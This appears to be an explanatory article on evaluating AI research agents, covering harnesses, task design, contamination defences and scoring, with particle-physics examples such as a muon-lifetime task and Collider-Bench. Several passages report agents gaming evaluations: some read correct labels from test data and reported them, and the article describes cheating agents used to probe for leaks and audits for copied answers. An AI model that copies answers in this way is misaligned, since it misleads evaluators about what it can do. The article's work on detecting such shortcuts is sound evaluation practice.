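# Evaluating AI agents on scientific research: tasks, harnesses and human supervision

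## The parts of a research-agent evaluation

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it do research tasks on a computer. The model itself takes in and produces text. The harness gives it instructions and data, runs the programs it writes, feeds their output back and repeats the cycle until the work ends. Researchers use such agents for data analysis, theory calculations and simulations. In particle physics, an agent can now carry out much of a measurement, from selecting the relevant collisions to building the final statistical fit.

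Evaluators give an agent a piece of research with a known or checkable answer and score the result. Errors can be hard to spot because a wrong analysis can run to completion and look like a right one. Physicists rely on expert review to catch such errors, but Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *HEP-Ex-Bench* that expert review does not scale. They instead built a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, from simulated collisions, where they know the right answers because they put them into the data.

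### The lifetime example

A much smaller measurement can show the parts of such a test. The muon is an unstable, heavier relative of the electron that reaches the Earth's surface in cosmic rays. Each muon decays after a random time. The mean lifetime τ is the time in which the decay rate of a large sample falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial value. To measure it, physicists record many decay times, plot the exponential curve and extract τ from its slope. *Mulan* (2021) describes how the MuLan experiment used this method to reach a precision of about one part per million.

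A student can do it less precisely with a few slabs of plastic that light up when a charged particle passes. Olsen (2026), in *Measurement of the Cosmic-Ray Muon Lifetime*, timed the delay between a first pulse, when a muon stopped in a slab, and a second pulse from its decay. The fit used the formula

N(t) = A·e^(−(t − t₀)/τ) + B

where N(t) is the expected count at delay t, t₀ is the shortest delay in the fit, A is the size of the signal there, and B is a constant background of unrelated pulses. The result was 2.04 ± 0.12 microseconds (µs), against an accepted value of 2.197 µs. Much depended on the background. One large data set gave 2.06 ± 0.11 µs with the constant B in the fit, and 1.85 ± 0.13 µs when Olsen instead subtracted a control sample of events. Olsen kept the first method for the final result and used the second as a cross-check, which is the kind of judgement a research task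 should test.

A numerical answer is incomplete without its uncertainty. *Single-Shot High-Energy Muon and Particle Radiography with a Multi-GeV Laser-Wakefield-Accelerator-Driven Source* (2026) describes a cosmic-ray calibration in which 136 muon candidates gave a lifetime of 2.12 ± 0.49 µs and 1,208 candidates gave 2.13 ± 0.12 µs. The two values are almost identical, but the smaller uncertainty on the second rules out far more possible lifetimes.

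Suppose an evaluator turns this into a test for an agent. The evaluator simulates about 1,200 decays of a muon-like particle with a lifetime of 2.60 µs, adds random background pulses, and gives the agent a file of counts, asking it to report the lifetime and its uncertainty. The evaluator changes the lifetime from its real value so that the agent can't skip the analysis and give the textbook number. Novák and colleagues do the same with the Higgs boson, whose real mass is 125 GeV (a unit of particle mass) but may be 115 GeV in one of their simulated data sets.

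Question-and-answer science tests do not measure this work. Such a test might ask for the mean lifetime of the muon and give full marks for 2.197 µs, which is the wrong answer in the counting task. Models also now score close to the maximum on these tests. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by PhD-level experts, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, well above the expert baseline of 70%. A high score is evidence of stored knowledge and short reasoning. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) criticizes all such tests for supplying no raw data and requiring no analysis. Some research errors can occur only when there is software to run. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) ask agents to find the stretches of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad regions, but the analysis program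 looks for narrow peaks by default. The program runs without reporting a problem and returns a result that looks complete but breaks up the regions and underestimates their total extent.

### The agent loop

In the terms of *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a model is a function from a context to an output. The context is all the text, and sometimes images, that the model receives in one call. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs from earlier in the work has to be in the context again. Supplying it is the harness's job. *MedicalHarness* (2026) breaks a harness into three procedures: C builds the context, U executes the model's chosen action and updates the state of the work, and T decides when to stop. One turn of the loop is then

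cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) = U(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at turn t (the history and the files so far), cₜ is the context, aₜ is the action the model outputs, and oₜ is the observation it gets back. The model samples aₜ at random from π(· | cₜ), its probability distribution over possible outputs, which is one reason the same agent can do a task well in one run and badly in another. After each turn, T determines whether the run continues.

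On the lifetime task the loop might go as follows.

1. The harness assembles its standing instructions, the task text and a list of available tools. The model puts out a command to print the start of the data file, and the harness runs it and adds the printout to the history.
2. The model writes a script that fits a plain exponential with no background. The script crashes because a software library is missing. The harness returns the error message, and the model rewrites the script without the library. The fit gives 3.4 µs.
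3. The model requests a plot of the fit. The counts flatten out at long delays where the curve keeps falling, so the model adds the constant B and gets 2.55 ± 0.15 µs.
4. The model writes this result to the answer file and requests no further tool. The harness takes that as the end.

The model wrote every line of physics here, but the harness could have changed the outcome at any turn by cutting the printout short, stopping at the first crash, or accepting 3.4 µs as final. In one study, Novák and colleagues ran Google's models in a harness called Antigravity, which ends a turn after 30 minutes of waiting, so they had to add a script that sent a fixed message asking the agent to continue. The other three harnesses in the study did not have this limit.

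An agent is one model running in one harness. For example, Claude is a model and Claude Code is a harness, a distinction that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes from the Claude Code documentation. Many writers call the harness a "scaffold", but *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the formulas, data and recipes that come with a task. Software engineers have long used "test harness" for the program that administers tests, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness from the evaluation harness.

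### From the run to the score

The task consists of the question, the material that comes with it and the standard for a good answer. The environment is the computer the agent works on, including its files, programs and network access. A run is one attempt from a fresh start. The budget limits a run's time, money, computing power, steps or tokens (the small units of text developers use to measure a model's work). Novák and colleagues allow 7.5 hours on a closed-off computer, with web access for looking up published methods. Huang and colleagues allow no network access.

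The reference result is the hidden answer, here 2.60 µs. The scorer, which may be a program, a person or another language model, compares the submission with it. For a number with an uncertainty, the scorer can start with the pull, z = (x − x_ref)/σ, where x is the reported value, σ its stated uncertainty and x_ref the reference. The agent's 2.55 ± 0.15 µs has a pull of −0.3 and passes. A remembered 2.197 µs with a made-up uncertainty of 0.10 µs has a pull of −4 and fails. But an answer of 2.2 ± 1.0 µs has a pull of −0.4, about as good as the real measurement's, although it is too imprecise to tell us much about the particle. This happened in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), where one agent's Higgs boson result agreed with the published one partly because its uncertainty was nearly three times as large. A scorer therefore has to check the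 size of the uncertainty as well as the pull.

Every part of the set-up can move the final score:

| Part | How it can change the score in the lifetime example |
|---|---|
| Model | It may never add the background term, and report 3.4 µs |
| Harness | It may end the run when the first script crashes |
| Task | A hint about the background removes the hardest step |
| Environment | A leftover file with the true lifetime allows copying |
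| Budget | A short time limit cuts off the second fit |
| Run | By chance, one attempt includes the plot and the next does not |
| Reference result | A mistake in it turns correct answers into failures |
| Scorer | A rule based on the pull alone rewards ± 1.0 µs |

The leftover file is a realistic worry. When Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ScienceAgentBench*, asked agents to train a predictive model, some agents read the correct labels from the test data and reported those, so the researchers had to replace the labels with dummy values. Scores also vary a good deal by chance. On the Higgs mass task of Novák and colleagues, the best run of Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89% of the score of an expert's analysis, while the average across its runs was 49%.

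### Where people enter

People shape the result at four points, only one of which is during the run. First, someone chooses the question. In the lifetime example, the evaluator has already decided that the data can answer it, which is often the difficult part of real research. Second, someone writes the prompt, and a phrase such as "allow for a constant background" reveals the step that the first fit missed. Third, a person watching the run may say that 3.4 µs looks too long. Fourth, whoever checks the final result may send it back or pick the best of five attempts, and either choice adds knowledge that the agent did not supply.

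Human help before a run is easy to overlook. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, asked agents to reproduce results from 60 published studies and found reproducibility problems in 18 of them. In one, the paper described a machine-learning model that considers a single feature at each split of the data, but the released code used all of them. An agent that followed the paper did not reproduce the advantage the paper reported. Experts repaired the problems they could resolve and dropped one study. On the remaining 59, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reproduced about 93%. That is a strong result, but experts had already removed the known contradictions from the tasks. The same experts could often turn an agent's failed attempt into a success by intervening.

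In other projects, people supervise the agent throughout. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes an agent's work on a collider analysis under explicit human supervision, with no technical barrier between the agent and outside information. The paper cautions against reading the study as a formally blinded benchmark. The study provides evidence about what a supervised agent can contribute, but measuring how much the supervision contributed would require a record of each intervention.

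### Three readings of one score

Suppose the agent returns an acceptable lifetime in eight runs out of ten. People will take this 80% as a measure of the model, of the agent, or of what a physicist could do with the agent's help. These are different quantities, and each needs its own experiment.

The experiment as described measures the agent. It needs repeated runs with the same model, harness, task and budget, and no human help after the start. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that an ordinary benchmark score is well defined only as a measurement of the agent, and that current reports don't provide enough to treat it as a property of the model. For example, in the study by Novák and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert analyses' score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. But the Gemini models ran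 only in Antigravity, the GPT models only in Codex and the Claude models only in Claude Code. The ranking therefore holds for those three agents, but the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

To learn about the model, an evaluator has to control the harness, because the harness can greatly change the score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting solved 51.3% of the tasks in one harness and 94.9% in another. An evaluator can run every model in the same harness (a locked-harness comparison) or run several models in each of several harnesses (a crossed comparison). Testing a model with no harness is impossible on a research task, because a bare model cannot open the data file. A locked-harness ranking strictly holds only for the harness used, since any harness may suit some models better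 than others. Any claim about what a model can do therefore applies only to a stated range of harnesses.

Measuring what a researcher can do with the agent requires an experiment with people, some working with the agent and some without it. AI researchers often call the difference between the two groups "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it presumes an improvement. The agent's unaided score is not enough, because the time a researcher saves also depends on how easy the bad runs are to spot. If two runs in ten are bad and have a visibly poor fit, a physicist loses a few minutes on them. If they look as clean as the other eight, the physicist has to check all ten and may save no time.

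Nadgir and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, in 50 sessions of up to three hours, half with an agent and half without. Each person's papers, and whether they used the agent, were assigned at random. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 unassisted sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after the initial set-up. The same model and harness, at the same effort setting, had solved 38 of 39 tasks on the group's benchmark, but nobody could have predicted from that score that the agent would save about half the time. The papers had no verified answers apart from their own published numbers, so the study measures speed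 but does not show whether researchers were right more often with the agent.

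## Turning a piece of research into a test task

Research rarely comes in a form that an evaluator can score. A paper may leave out settings, rely on data that nobody else can get, or end in a judgement on which experts disagree. Someone has to pick out a part with a checkable answer and make it run on another computer. For the data-analysis benchmark ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues report that a trained annotator needed at least 2.5 to 3 hours to adapt one existing program. Writing a new problem takes much longer. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that each of their physics problems took more than 40 hours of expert work on average.

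### Building the task

**Choosing a source.** Most tasks start from a published paper, a researcher's unpublished work or a simulation. Chen and colleagues used only peer-reviewed papers that had released their code and data under permissive licences. Miao, Jin and colleagues adapted 100 papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* for *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*. They left out studies that were mainly experimental or that needed inaccessible data, specialized simulation platforms or too much computing power. Evaluators can hardly avoid such choices, but the resulting benchmarks over-represent research that takes few resources to repeat.

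**Fixing the question and the output.** An evaluator can't score an open-ended task such as "study these muon decays", so the task has to specify what to report, as in "write the mean lifetime and its one-standard-deviation uncertainty, in microseconds, to this file". A useful standard for this, from *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is that an expert who reads the solution should have no objections to it.

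**Deciding what to withhold.** The evaluator has to withhold the reference result and any hints about the method, such as mention of a background in the lifetime task. Chen and colleagues kept their instructions short and put the experts' advice, up to three pieces per task, in a separate note that an evaluator can include or leave out. The note made little difference to the best score in their original tests, which was 32.4% without it and 34.3% with it.

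**Packaging the data and software.** The task should run the same way on any machine, so evaluators usually put it in a container, an isolated environment with fixed software. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format called Harbor, in which each task is a folder with an instruction, a settings file, a build file for the container, a reference solution and a test script. For the lifetime task, the container would hold the file of counts and a fitting library, and the reference solution would be a script that fits the exponential with a background.

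**Having an expert solve the task.** The person who wrote a task knows what it is meant to ask, so someone else should try it. Chen and colleagues had nine subject experts review their tasks, then revised 41 instructions and removed three tasks as unrepresentative. The annotators then ran one another's tasks, refined 29 more and dropped one because its own program gave different results from run to run. An independent solution also shows how precise a good answer can be. With 1,200 decays and no background, the smallest achievable uncertainty on the lifetime is about τ/√N = 2.60 µs/√1,200 ≈ 0.08 µs. An agent that reports ± 0.02 µs has made a mistake, even if its central value is right.

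**Looking for leaks and shortcuts.** A leak gives the agent the answer. The simulation script may still be in the container, or the data file may be called "tau260". A shortcut lets the agent score without doing the work, as when it reports the textbook lifetime and the evaluator forgot to use a different value. One way to find both is to tell an agent to cheat. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, reviewers of that benchmark run a cheating agent on each task, along with an ordinary strong agent and an "oracle" that submits the reference solution. If the oracle fails, the task or its tests are broken.

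**Trying the task on strong agents.** Failed runs often reveal an ambiguous instruction or a test that rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. For CritPt, physicists and AI researchers read model responses together to find such faults, but they avoided selecting problems based on how one model behaved. Other evaluators use these trials to remove easy tasks, which keeps a benchmark useful for longer but lowers the scores of the models used in the trials.

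### Data analysis

ScienceAgentBench was an early attempt to do all this with real data. Its 102 tasks come from 44 papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and neuroscience. For every task, the agent writes a single Python program, which the evaluator runs and checks against a task-specific criterion. In one task, the agent trains a model to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators approved it. It passes if the model reaches a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77 on the test data. (ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In another, the agent looks for existing antiviral drugs that might work against COVID, and passes if its top five match the reference program's.

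Any method that predicts well enough passes the first criterion. The second is harder to defend, because an agent would fail if it built a sensible model that ranked the drugs differently. Tasks taken from published code often have this problem, since the code gives one answer and doesn't show how many others would be acceptable.

On the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the best agent in 2024 solved 32.4% of the tasks with three attempts at each. The top entry on the public leaderboard is OpenAI's o3, with 33.3% in one run, and GPT-5 has 30.4%. The leaderboard includes no model released after August 2025, so these scores are very weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

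### Theory calculations

A theory problem can fit entirely in the prompt, so a model can attempt it without a harness. TPBench has 57 problems, mostly in cosmology and high-energy physics, with 21 at undergraduate level, 25 at graduate level and 11 at research level. A research-level problem is about the size of one difficult step in a paper. In early 2025, o3-mini solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones.

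CritPt is harder. Each of its 71 challenges is about as difficult as a warm-up project that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. More than 50 physicists wrote the challenges from their own research and split them into 190 smaller steps, called checkpoints. They chose answers that are hard to guess, because physics results are often 0, 1/2 or π. Where a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right.

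The published example shows how a computer can check a formula. It concerns a circuit that prepares four quantum bits using two error-prone gates. With probability p, a gate causes one of 15 equally likely errors. For the state in this example, three of the 15 do no harm, so each gate leaves the state intact with probability 1 − 12p/15. The fidelity, a measure of how close the result is to the intended state, is then

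F = (1 − 12p/15)²

A model might instead answer 1 − 8p/5 + 16p²/25. This is the same formula multiplied out, but a program that compares text would mark it wrong. CritPt's grader uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The simplest such check subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result. If the result is zero, the answers are equal.

SymPy may fail to simplify the difference between two equal expressions to zero when that difference is complicated, so Zhu and colleagues added their own routines for particular problems. For the most complicated answers, they ask the model for a Python function and compare its outputs with the reference values at chosen inputs. Chung and colleagues require a function for every TPBench problem.

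A grader should include inputs at which plausible mistakes visibly change the answer. Suppose a model drops the last term and answers 1 − 8p/5. At p = 0.001, this differs from the correct value by less than one part in a million and would pass under a loose tolerance. At p = 0.1, the wrong formula gives 0.840 instead of 0.846.

None of this checks the derivation. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) describes an agent that splits each TPBench solution into about eight steps and checks the algebra with SymPy scripts. The paper cautions that the resulting score is an automated judgement and can be wrong.

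When CritPt appeared in September 2025, the best model without tools, GPT-5, averaged 5.7% on the full challenges and 15.3% on the checkpoints. Running code raised its challenge score to 10.6%, and adding web search raised it only to 12.6%. The small gain from search is good evidence that the answers were not online. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%, also without an agent harness, which is about six times GPT-5's 5.7%. The physicists have since released a revised set, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the 40 hardest of v2's 70 problems in an overall index, and models can run code while solving them. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

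### Simulation and experiment planning

Both kinds of task above have one or a few correct answers. In experiment planning, the agent chooses what to measure, so the evaluator needs to know the result of any measurement the agent might choose. Only a simulation can provide those results at reasonable cost.

Ding and Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, simulate a year in a greenhouse with four compartments. The agent picks six settings for each crop, such as day temperature and hours of extra light. A crop takes 180 days, so there is time for about two rounds. The agent can't change the settings of a growing crop, and if it stops one early it loses the crop. It also doesn't know the crop variety or the physical properties of the building. At the end it recommends one set of settings, π, and a private program computes the score

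J(π) = (1/6) Σ_w Σ_d m(π, d, w)

where m is the profit per square metre before fixed costs, w runs over three years of weather that the agent never saw, and d over two planting dates. An agent can't do well by fitting its settings to the weather of the year it experienced.

A profit of €29 means nothing by itself, so Ding and Feng provide two points of comparison. One is a standard grower's setting, used with no experiments. The other is a Bayesian optimizer, a numerical method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. They tested three low-cost models on 48 simulated sites and also asked each for a recommendation before it had run any experiment. Scores are in euros per square metre:

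| Method | Before experiments | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimizer | 29.34 (starts from the grower's setting) | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Standard grower's setting | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the models did roughly as well as an ordinary grower does at the start. Comparing them with the optimizer is partly unfair, because it began with the grower's setting and they did not. But the optimizer also gained more during the year, €4.28 compared with €1.27 to €2.65 for the models. In at least 94% of their campaigns, the models planted nothing new until the first round of crops had finished, so they couldn't use readings from growing crops to plan the next ones. The optimizer did plant new crops mid-season, but access to those readings did not improve its result. SlowLab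 therefore can't yet show whether an agent is good at acting on early evidence, because such evidence seems to help very little in this simulation.

The result also depends on the simulator. When Ding and Feng raised the heat exchange through the side walls above its normal range on 16 of the sites, the models' deficits shrank, and MiMo slightly outperformed the optimizer. Errors in the baseline can distort the result too. An earlier version of the optimizer did worse than the grower's setting, which would have made almost any agent look good. Its replacement then mistakenly ran with two sets of inputs in different orders. Correcting this increased GLM's deficit from a statistically insignificant €1.43 to a significant €3.99.

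### Tasks from researchers' own work

Terminal-Bench-Science covers all these kinds of work and more. A group led from Stanford University released version 0.1 in August 2026. It has 70 tasks: 19 in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the Earth sciences. In one, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written rules. In another, it writes a computer-checkable proof of a published theorem.

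Researchers publicly propose tasks on GitHub, based on their own work. If reviewers judge a proposal realistic and worth testing, the contributor builds the task. Specialists in the field then check the science, technical reviewers check the construction and the tests, and a final reviewer checks the overall quality. Reviewers approved 464 of the 920 proposals. Contributors submitted 386 finished or partly finished tasks, and the release includes 70 of them.

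Each agent ran every task three times. In Terminal-Bench's launch results, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 22.4%. Reviewers had used these same two models to make sure that the tasks were hard enough. Because this filtered out work that Opus 5 could do easily, the 30.0% is not an estimate of how much scientific computing it could do.

Scores rose quickly. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark with a grant, GPT-6 Astra has 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 has 63.3%; both models came out in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% for the model of that name and 75.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2. Some of this rise could come from the filtering, since a new model may not share the weaknesses of the two models used to choose the tasks, but most of it is probably real progress. Comparisons between sources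 need care because Snorkel AI gives Claude Fable 5.1 40.0%, while Anthropic gives it 52.6%. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Defences against memorized answers

A model may have seen a task or its answer in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The answer can also leak during the run, through a file or a web search. In both cases the agent gets credit for research it did not do. Evaluators have four main defences:

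| Defence | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden target set in a simulation | Recall of a known value | Knowledge of typical values |
| Unpublished problem | Recall and web search | A close published relative, or a lucky guess |
| Private answers or tasks | Training on the solutions | Anything seen by people with special access |
| Altered data or results | Reciting a published number or program | The published method |

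The main drawback of hidden targets is a loss of realism. Ding and Feng did not calibrate their simulator to a real greenhouse, and it failed an outside check on temperature and humidity. An agent that does well in the simulator may have learned nothing useful to a grower. But hiding the targets reduces openness only a little. Ding and Feng released their code and kept secret only the random seeds that generate the test sites. They also published a digital fingerprint of each seed, so anyone can later confirm that they did not swap the sites.

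Unpublished problems can stay close to real research, but they take experts a great deal of time to write. They also tend to be small, because a self-contained question with one exact answer leaves out much of what makes research difficult. To keep them unpublished, the evaluator has to keep the solutions private. Zhu and colleagues published the solution to one of their 71 challenges. For the other 70, a grading server accepts only complete sets of answers, at most ten times a day per account, and returns only the overall score. This makes it slow to find the right answers by trial and error, but it also prevents outside physicists from checking whether the reference answers are correct.

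Keeping problems private is a serious drawback because reference answers are often wrong and fewer people can check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a mathematics benchmark with only 12 public problems out of 338. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. More mathematicians might have caught these errors sooner if they could have read the problems. The problems were also not private from everyone, since OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

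Terminal-Bench-Science, by contrast, develops its tasks in public. Anyone can report a faulty task, but any later model may have trained on the tasks. Epoch AI notes that the original Terminal-Bench puts a canary string in its files. This distinctive piece of text helps developers check whether the tasks have ended up in their training data, but only if they search for it.

Altering the data takes less work. Chen and colleagues removed five random data points from each test set, so that a program reproduced from memory would load the original data and produce the wrong number of predictions. They couldn't do this where it would have left a hole in a map. Miao and colleagues changed the problems in their physics papers so that the published results no longer answered them. This meant the new answers couldn't be checked against the papers, and experts had to validate every task again. Miao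 and colleagues also turned off web search, which removes the most obvious source of leaked answers but also a tool that every working physicist uses.

An evaluator can also directly measure how much an agent brings from memory by asking for an answer before giving it any data. Ding and Feng did this when they collected recommendations before the first experiment. In the lifetime task, the evaluator would describe the particle and ask for its lifetime without giving the counts. An answer of 2.197 µs would mean the agent is recalling the real muon, while 2.60 µs would mean there is a leak.

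## Scoring a numerical result against a reference

The pull works for one number with an uncertainty, but many research results are sets of numbers, such as the counts in a histogram, and often come without uncertainties. The evaluator then has to decide how to measure the distance between the whole set and the reference result, and how much distance to allow. In *COLLIDER-BENCH*, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) made both decisions for a benchmark of particle-physics calculations.

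### The Collider-Bench tasks

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons, and detectors record the particles that come out of each collision. Physicists call each record an event. To search for a new particle, they select events with features it would produce, such as a high-energy photon and an imbalance in momentum, which suggests that something invisible escaped. They sort these events into bins and compare the counts with what known physics predicts. They also simulate how many events the new particle would add to each bin, because otherwise they can't tell whether the data rule it out.

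To reuse a published search for a different particle, a theorist has to rebuild the analysis from the paper. Theorists usually check the rebuilt version by testing whether it reproduces the paper's own predictions for a particle it already covers. Collider-Bench turns this check into ten tasks from four searches by the LHC's CMS experiment. In one task, the agent predicts the counts in four bins for a theory in which collisions produce pairs of hypothetical particles called gluinos.

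The agent gets the paper, an empty results file and public software for simulating collisions and the detector. Each paper leaves out details, and the public detector simulation only approximates the software that CMS uses internally, so the agent has to fill the gaps with sensible choices. Faroughy and colleagues ran six agents three times on each task, with a limit of 2.5 hours per run and no human help.

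### Distance, total and shape

The main score is the relative L² distance. If ŷₖ is the predicted count in bin k and yₖ is the reference count, then

d = √( Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ yₖ² )

A perfect prediction has a distance of 0, and a histogram full of zeros has a distance of 1. A prediction passes if its distance is below 0.33.

Two further measures help to find the cause of an error. The normalization error compares the totals, Ŷ and Y:

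δ = |Ŷ − Y| / Y

The shape error applies the distance formula to the fraction of events in each bin, p̂ₖ = ŷₖ/Ŷ, instead of the counts, so it does not depend on the totals.

Suppose the reference counts are (40, 20, 10). A prediction of (60, 30, 15) is off by 20, 10 and 5, so its distance is √(525/2,100) = 0.50. A prediction of (30, 20, 20) is off by −10, 0 and 10, for a distance of √(200/2,100) ≈ 0.31.

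| Prediction | Distance | Normalization error | Shape error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 30, 15) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Fail |
| (30, 20, 20) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | Pass |
| (40, 20, 0) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.27 | Pass |

The prediction that fails may contain only one mistake, such as a production rate that is 50% too high. Multiplying every count by 2/3 would then make it match the reference exactly. The prediction (30, 20, 20) passes even though it has events in the wrong bins, which no rescaling can correct.

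The prediction of (40, 20, 0) has the smallest distance of the three, although it misses the last bin entirely. Squaring the differences makes the fullest bins dominate. Faroughy and colleagues chose this because counts in sparse bins depend more on details of the simulation. That is reasonable for checking the bulk of a distribution, but a search can be most sensitive in its emptiest bins, where known physics contributes little. An evaluator who cares about those bins should divide each difference by its expected uncertainty before squaring it.

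The distance is also larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor. A prediction ten times too small has a distance of 0.9, while one ten times too large has a distance of 9. Menzo and colleagues avoid this by comparing logarithms. They give credit of 10^(−D), where D for a single value is the absolute value of log₁₀(predicted/reference). An answer that is a factor of two too high or too low gets half credit.

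### What a pass means

The 0.33 threshold comes from a supervised baseline. For each task, a physicist worked with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The agent wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and made judgement calls, such as which production rate to use. The largest distance among these results was 0.33, and Faroughy and colleagues used that as the limit for every task.

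A pass therefore means that the agent came at least as close to the published counts as the physicist did on the physicist's worst task. The agent can pass even if it did worse than the physicist on the same task. If the physicist reached an error of 0.10 on an easy task, an agent with 0.30 would still pass. A passing prediction may also be too inaccurate to rule out a theory, since one with the right shape passes even if it is 32% too high. Faroughy and colleagues call the criterion deliberately lenient. It is also fragile, because a second attempt by the physicist at one difficult task could move the limit for all ten.

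The comparison with the physicist isn't entirely fair to the unaided agents, because they never saw the reference. The supervised work included comparing the final counts with the reference, and the physicist judged whether a discrepancy came from the detector simulation or from a mistake in the code. The gap between the supervised and unaided results therefore reflects this feedback as well as the physicist's expertise.

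### Results and their causes

No agent reliably matched the supervised baseline. The table shows the number of tasks on which each agent averaged below 0.33 across its runs, for the full distance and for the shape error. The median is calculated from each agent's task averages.

| Agent | Distance below 0.33 | Shape error below 0.33 | Median distance | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.46 | $10.71 |
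| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.51 | $14.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.76 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.90 | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.99 | $0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 0 of 8 | 0 of 9 | 80 | $1.09 |

One run can pass when the average does not, so these figures are not pass rates. On one photon task, for example, Opus 4.7 had a mean distance of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.38. DeepSeek-V4's median of 0.99 is about what an agent would get for submitting zeros.

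The two strongest agents usually got the shape right and the total wrong. In the most extreme case, Opus 4.7 averaged a distance of 11.3 on one task with a shape error of 0.04. Its histograms were nearly perfect in proportion but contained about twelve times too many events on average. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem on another task, with a distance of 0.71 and a shape error of 0.68. A single multiplication would have fixed most of Opus 4.7's error, even though the distances alone make it look like the worse mistake.

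The way physicists calculate a count explains why the two errors separate so cleanly:

ŷₖ ≈ L · R · B · fₖ

Here L is the size of the data set, R is the rate at which collisions produce the new particle, B is the probability that it decays in the relevant way, and fₖ is the fraction of simulated events that end up in bin k. L, R and B are the same for every bin, so a mistake in any of them changes the histogram's total but not its shape. Some agents used the rate for the wrong process or the wrong particle mass. Others mixed incompatible conventions, or calculated a rate but didn't apply it to the histogram.

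Faroughy and colleagues also gave the agents simpler versions of the tasks that asked only for the shape. The shape errors were similar to those in the full tasks, especially for the best agents, so having to work out the total did not cause them. A separate tool for checking production rates could therefore improve the full scores a good deal without changing the event selection.

In another test, GPT-5.5 had to work without the detector simulation it had used before. The agent wrote its own rough substitute and scored about as well on several tasks as it had with the simulation. Its scores were clearly worse only on the tasks from one photon search. A good score on the other tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent modelled the detector carefully.

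The six models date from May 2026 or earlier. Novák and colleagues provide the closest evidence on newer ones, using four tasks with simulated CMS data. On three of the tasks, no run by any of the 11 models they tested reached the score of the expert's analysis. On the fourth, calibrating energy measurements, six runs of Gemini 4 Argon exceeded the expert's score. The expert's uncertainties on that task were about twice as large as those of the best agents, so the runs beat the reference partly because the expert was cautious.

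### Checking where the numbers came from

An agent could score well on Collider-Bench by copying, since the reference counts come from public papers. The benchmark's dataset page, *Collider-Bench*, omits these values, but the agents' tools include a program that searches HEPData, a public archive of physics results. The instructions forbid copying from HEPData. To check that agents obeyed, Faroughy and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 do a provenance audit of each run's files and a long extract of its log.

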